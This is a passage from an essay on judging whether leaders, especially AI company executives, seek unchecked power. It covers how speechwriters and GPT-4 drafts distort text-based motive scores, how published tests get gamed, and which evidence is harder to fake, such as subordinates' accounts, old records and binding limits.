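Some leaders have little style of their own to measure. In *The Craft of Presidential Speechwriting*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Craig Smith, a speechwriter for President Gerald Ford, recalls reading all of Ford's speeches to find his style. He decided that Ford did not have one and told his boss that it "depends on who's writing."

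Even a leader who writes well may take advice on a speech. Abraham Lincoln planned to end his first inaugural address by asking whether it would be peace or the sword. William Seward, his incoming secretary of state, suggested a gentler ending, which Lincoln reworked into the line about "the better angels of our nature". The change replaced a threat with an appeal to friendship in a speech David Winter later scored for power imagery. Lincoln accepted the change, so the final text is still evidence of how he wanted to deal with the South, but it is less convincing as evidence of a motive he could not help expressing.

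Speechwriters don't script interviews, but media trainers teach executives to steer hostile questions back to a prepared message. In experiments that varied how long speakers had to prepare, Bond and DePaulo found that prepared statements seemed slightly more honest than unprepared ones, and that observers had slightly more trouble telling which prepared statements were lies.

AI drafts could distort scores much more than human editing does. Savoy (2024), in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, had two OpenAI models write State of the Union addresses in the style of six presidents, from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden. Each prompt included the president's real address from that year. He then counted pronouns, because earlier research had found that people of higher status say "we" and "you" more and "I" less. A simple status score adds the percentages of "we" and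 "you" words and subtracts the percentage of "I" words:

| Author | "We" words | "You" words | "I" words | Status score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.30% | 0.46% | 0.68% | 8.1 |
| Six presidents together | 4.22% | 0.67% | 1.20% | 3.7 |
| Trump, the highest president | 4.17% | 0.80% | 1.16% | 3.8 |
| Biden, the lowest president | 3.33% | 1.37% | 1.98% | 2.7 |

The gap between GPT-4 and the presidents is four times as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest president. A leader who started using GPT-4's drafts would seem to have gained much status, though only the writer had changed. The same drafts would make a chief executive look modest to anyone who treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of narcissism.

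These models are old, and newer ones can imitate a person's style much better. That removes the obvious distortion but makes the underlying problem worse, because a leader could ask for whatever style they wanted to be known for.

### Why a published test stops working

Winter's categories are public, and so is the code for Ring's automated motive scorer. Any press office could run a draft through it and change the phrases that count as power images. The keynote speech invented earlier to explain the scoring contained three. Each takes a moment to remove:

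| Original | Edited | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|
| When regulators hesitated, we persuaded them to let hospitals use it | Regulators agreed that hospitals could use it | Persuasion |
| Today the whole world is watching this company | Today people in many countries use our products | Prestige |
| We sent a team to advise schools that had not asked for help | A team is working with several schools | Unsolicited help |

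The company has done exactly the same things, but its chief's score has fallen from far above any president's to zero.

Companies already edit their reports to suit the software that analyzes them. In 2011 two finance researchers published a list of words that sound negative in company reports, and investors began to build it into their programs. Sean Cao, Wei Jiang and colleagues studied companies whose reports are downloaded especially often by machines in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (2023). After 2011 these companies reduced their use of words on the new list, relative to negative words that appeared only in an older, more general list.

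No AI company is known to edit its leaders' speeches to lower their scores for power ambition, probably because nothing depends on those scores yet. If regulators or boards began to use them, the leaders with the largest communications teams would be best able to lower theirs. A low score would then be weak evidence of low ambition, because leaders would have a reason to seek one. Texts that leaders produced before the scores existed would still be useful evidence.

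Body language can also mislead observers. People everywhere expect liars to avoid eye contact, so a coach can teach a leader to hold an interviewer's gaze, which will reassure viewers even though eye contact has almost nothing to do with honesty.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Jervis's distinction between signals and indices suggests asking how much a leader would have to do, and for how long, to fake each kind of evidence:

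| Evidence | Who shapes it | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech | The leader and the writers | An afternoon of editing |
| Unscripted interview | The leader, often after coaching | Self-control through hours of questions |
| Private messages | The leader, perhaps with a lawsuit in mind | Care with every correspondent for years |
| Subordinates' accounts | Many people with motives of their own | Treating nearly all of them well, or keeping them quiet |
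| Records from before the leader was important | The leader, with little reason yet to pretend | Great foresight, or getting rid of the records |
| A limit the leader cannot undo | Lawyers, courts and outside overseers | Giving up the power itself |

Evidence that is hard to fake can still be wrong or irrelevant. Bashar al-Assad's years as an eye doctor in London were genuine, but they did not indicate what he would do as president.

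In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann proposed developing tests that people cannot manipulate. They worried about leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits, particularly those with enough self-control to hide them. Such people would lie on a questionnaire, so the proposal includes research into measures such as brain imaging.

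Nobody has shown that a brain scan can detect a wish for unchecked power, and validating such a scan would probably require scanning many future usurpers before they acted. A person can also spoil a scan by moving or by thinking about something else. Most importantly, the traits on the list differ from power ambition, so a leader could show no malevolence on any test and still refuse to give up control.

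### Asking the people who worked for them

Subordinates see how a leader behaves when there is no camera and little reason to be charming. A 2010 meta-analysis by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance better than the person's own ratings did. No comparable study has tested whether subordinates can predict who will refuse to give up power, but subordinates can describe relevant events, such as what happened to the last person who overruled the leader.

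Some subordinates have grudges. A manager dismissed for poor work may resent the leader for life, and former employees of AI companies often work for a rival. Those who volunteer to talk are also unlikely to be typical. It would be fairer to ask the same questions of everyone who had reported directly to the leader over several years, and to ask what they saw rather than what they think of the leader's character. Interviewers would also record who told them about anything they did not see themselves. Without that record, several of the accusations against Sam Altman in 2023 would look independent, although they came partly from Mira Murati.

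Companies can also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI this power over the shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism and said it would stop enforcing those terms.

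Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It would help someone who found that a chief executive had ordered hidden loyalties built into a model, but probably not someone who had only watched the chief executive push out everyone who disagreed.

### Old records and binding limits

Leaders had less reason to pretend in records written before the stakes were high, such as the 2017 emails between OpenAI's founders. Observers should collect such records about the next group of leaders before they become powerful. An AI company could ask each new executive to write down which decisions the board should be able to overrule and when it should dismiss the executive, then have an outside party keep the answers. Any executive could write a reassuring answer, but a later change of mind would be easy to see.

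A binding limit, by contrast, restrains a leader whether they were lying or sincere. Governments already pay more attention to acts than to words. Researchers who analysed more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 found that Soviet actions that involved sacrifice or risk influenced the White House's beliefs more than anything Soviet leaders said, in public or in private.

Leaders can choose limits that look stricter than they are. An outside overseer is a weak check if the leader appoints them, controls what they learn or can abolish the post. The best test is to imagine that the leader no longer accepts the limits and work out how he could escape them. The audits that Forethought proposes can pass this test if the auditors do not depend on the person they are checking.

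### False alarms, privacy and political misuse

Any test of many leaders for a rare motive will wrongly flag some who don't have it. In a 2003 review of the polygraph, a machine that records signs of stress such as sweating and a faster pulse, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom were spies. If the test was sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. Spies can also pass, as Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, did twice while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

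A leader accused of secretly wanting unchecked power has no good way to disprove it, since an observer can explain good conduct as waiting for the right moment and a denial as something any leader would say. So an accusation should rest on something the leader did and can answer for, such as misleading a director.

Privacy is a serious objection to brain scans and searches of old messages, but a much weaker one to examining a company's voting rules. The United States has barred most private employers from giving lie-detector tests since 1988. People who seek exceptional power can reasonably expect closer scrutiny of how they use it, though a leader's supporters might argue that people who run powerful companies are entitled to the same protection as anyone else. Pilots and nuclear workers already accept checks that would be intrusive in other jobs. The case for closer scrutiny justifies questions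 about how a chief executive treats the board more easily than questions about his or her childhood or health.

Political misuse may be the hardest problem to solve in testing leaders for dangerous motives. A government that could disqualify people for such motives would be tempted to find them in its opponents, and a company could use the same accusation to hurt a rival. Publishing the criteria in advance and applying them to everyone would reduce this risk, but would also make the test easier to cheat. Rules that bind whoever holds the job, such as one letting a board dismiss any chief executive, avoid this trade-off because they don't require accusing the current leader of anything.
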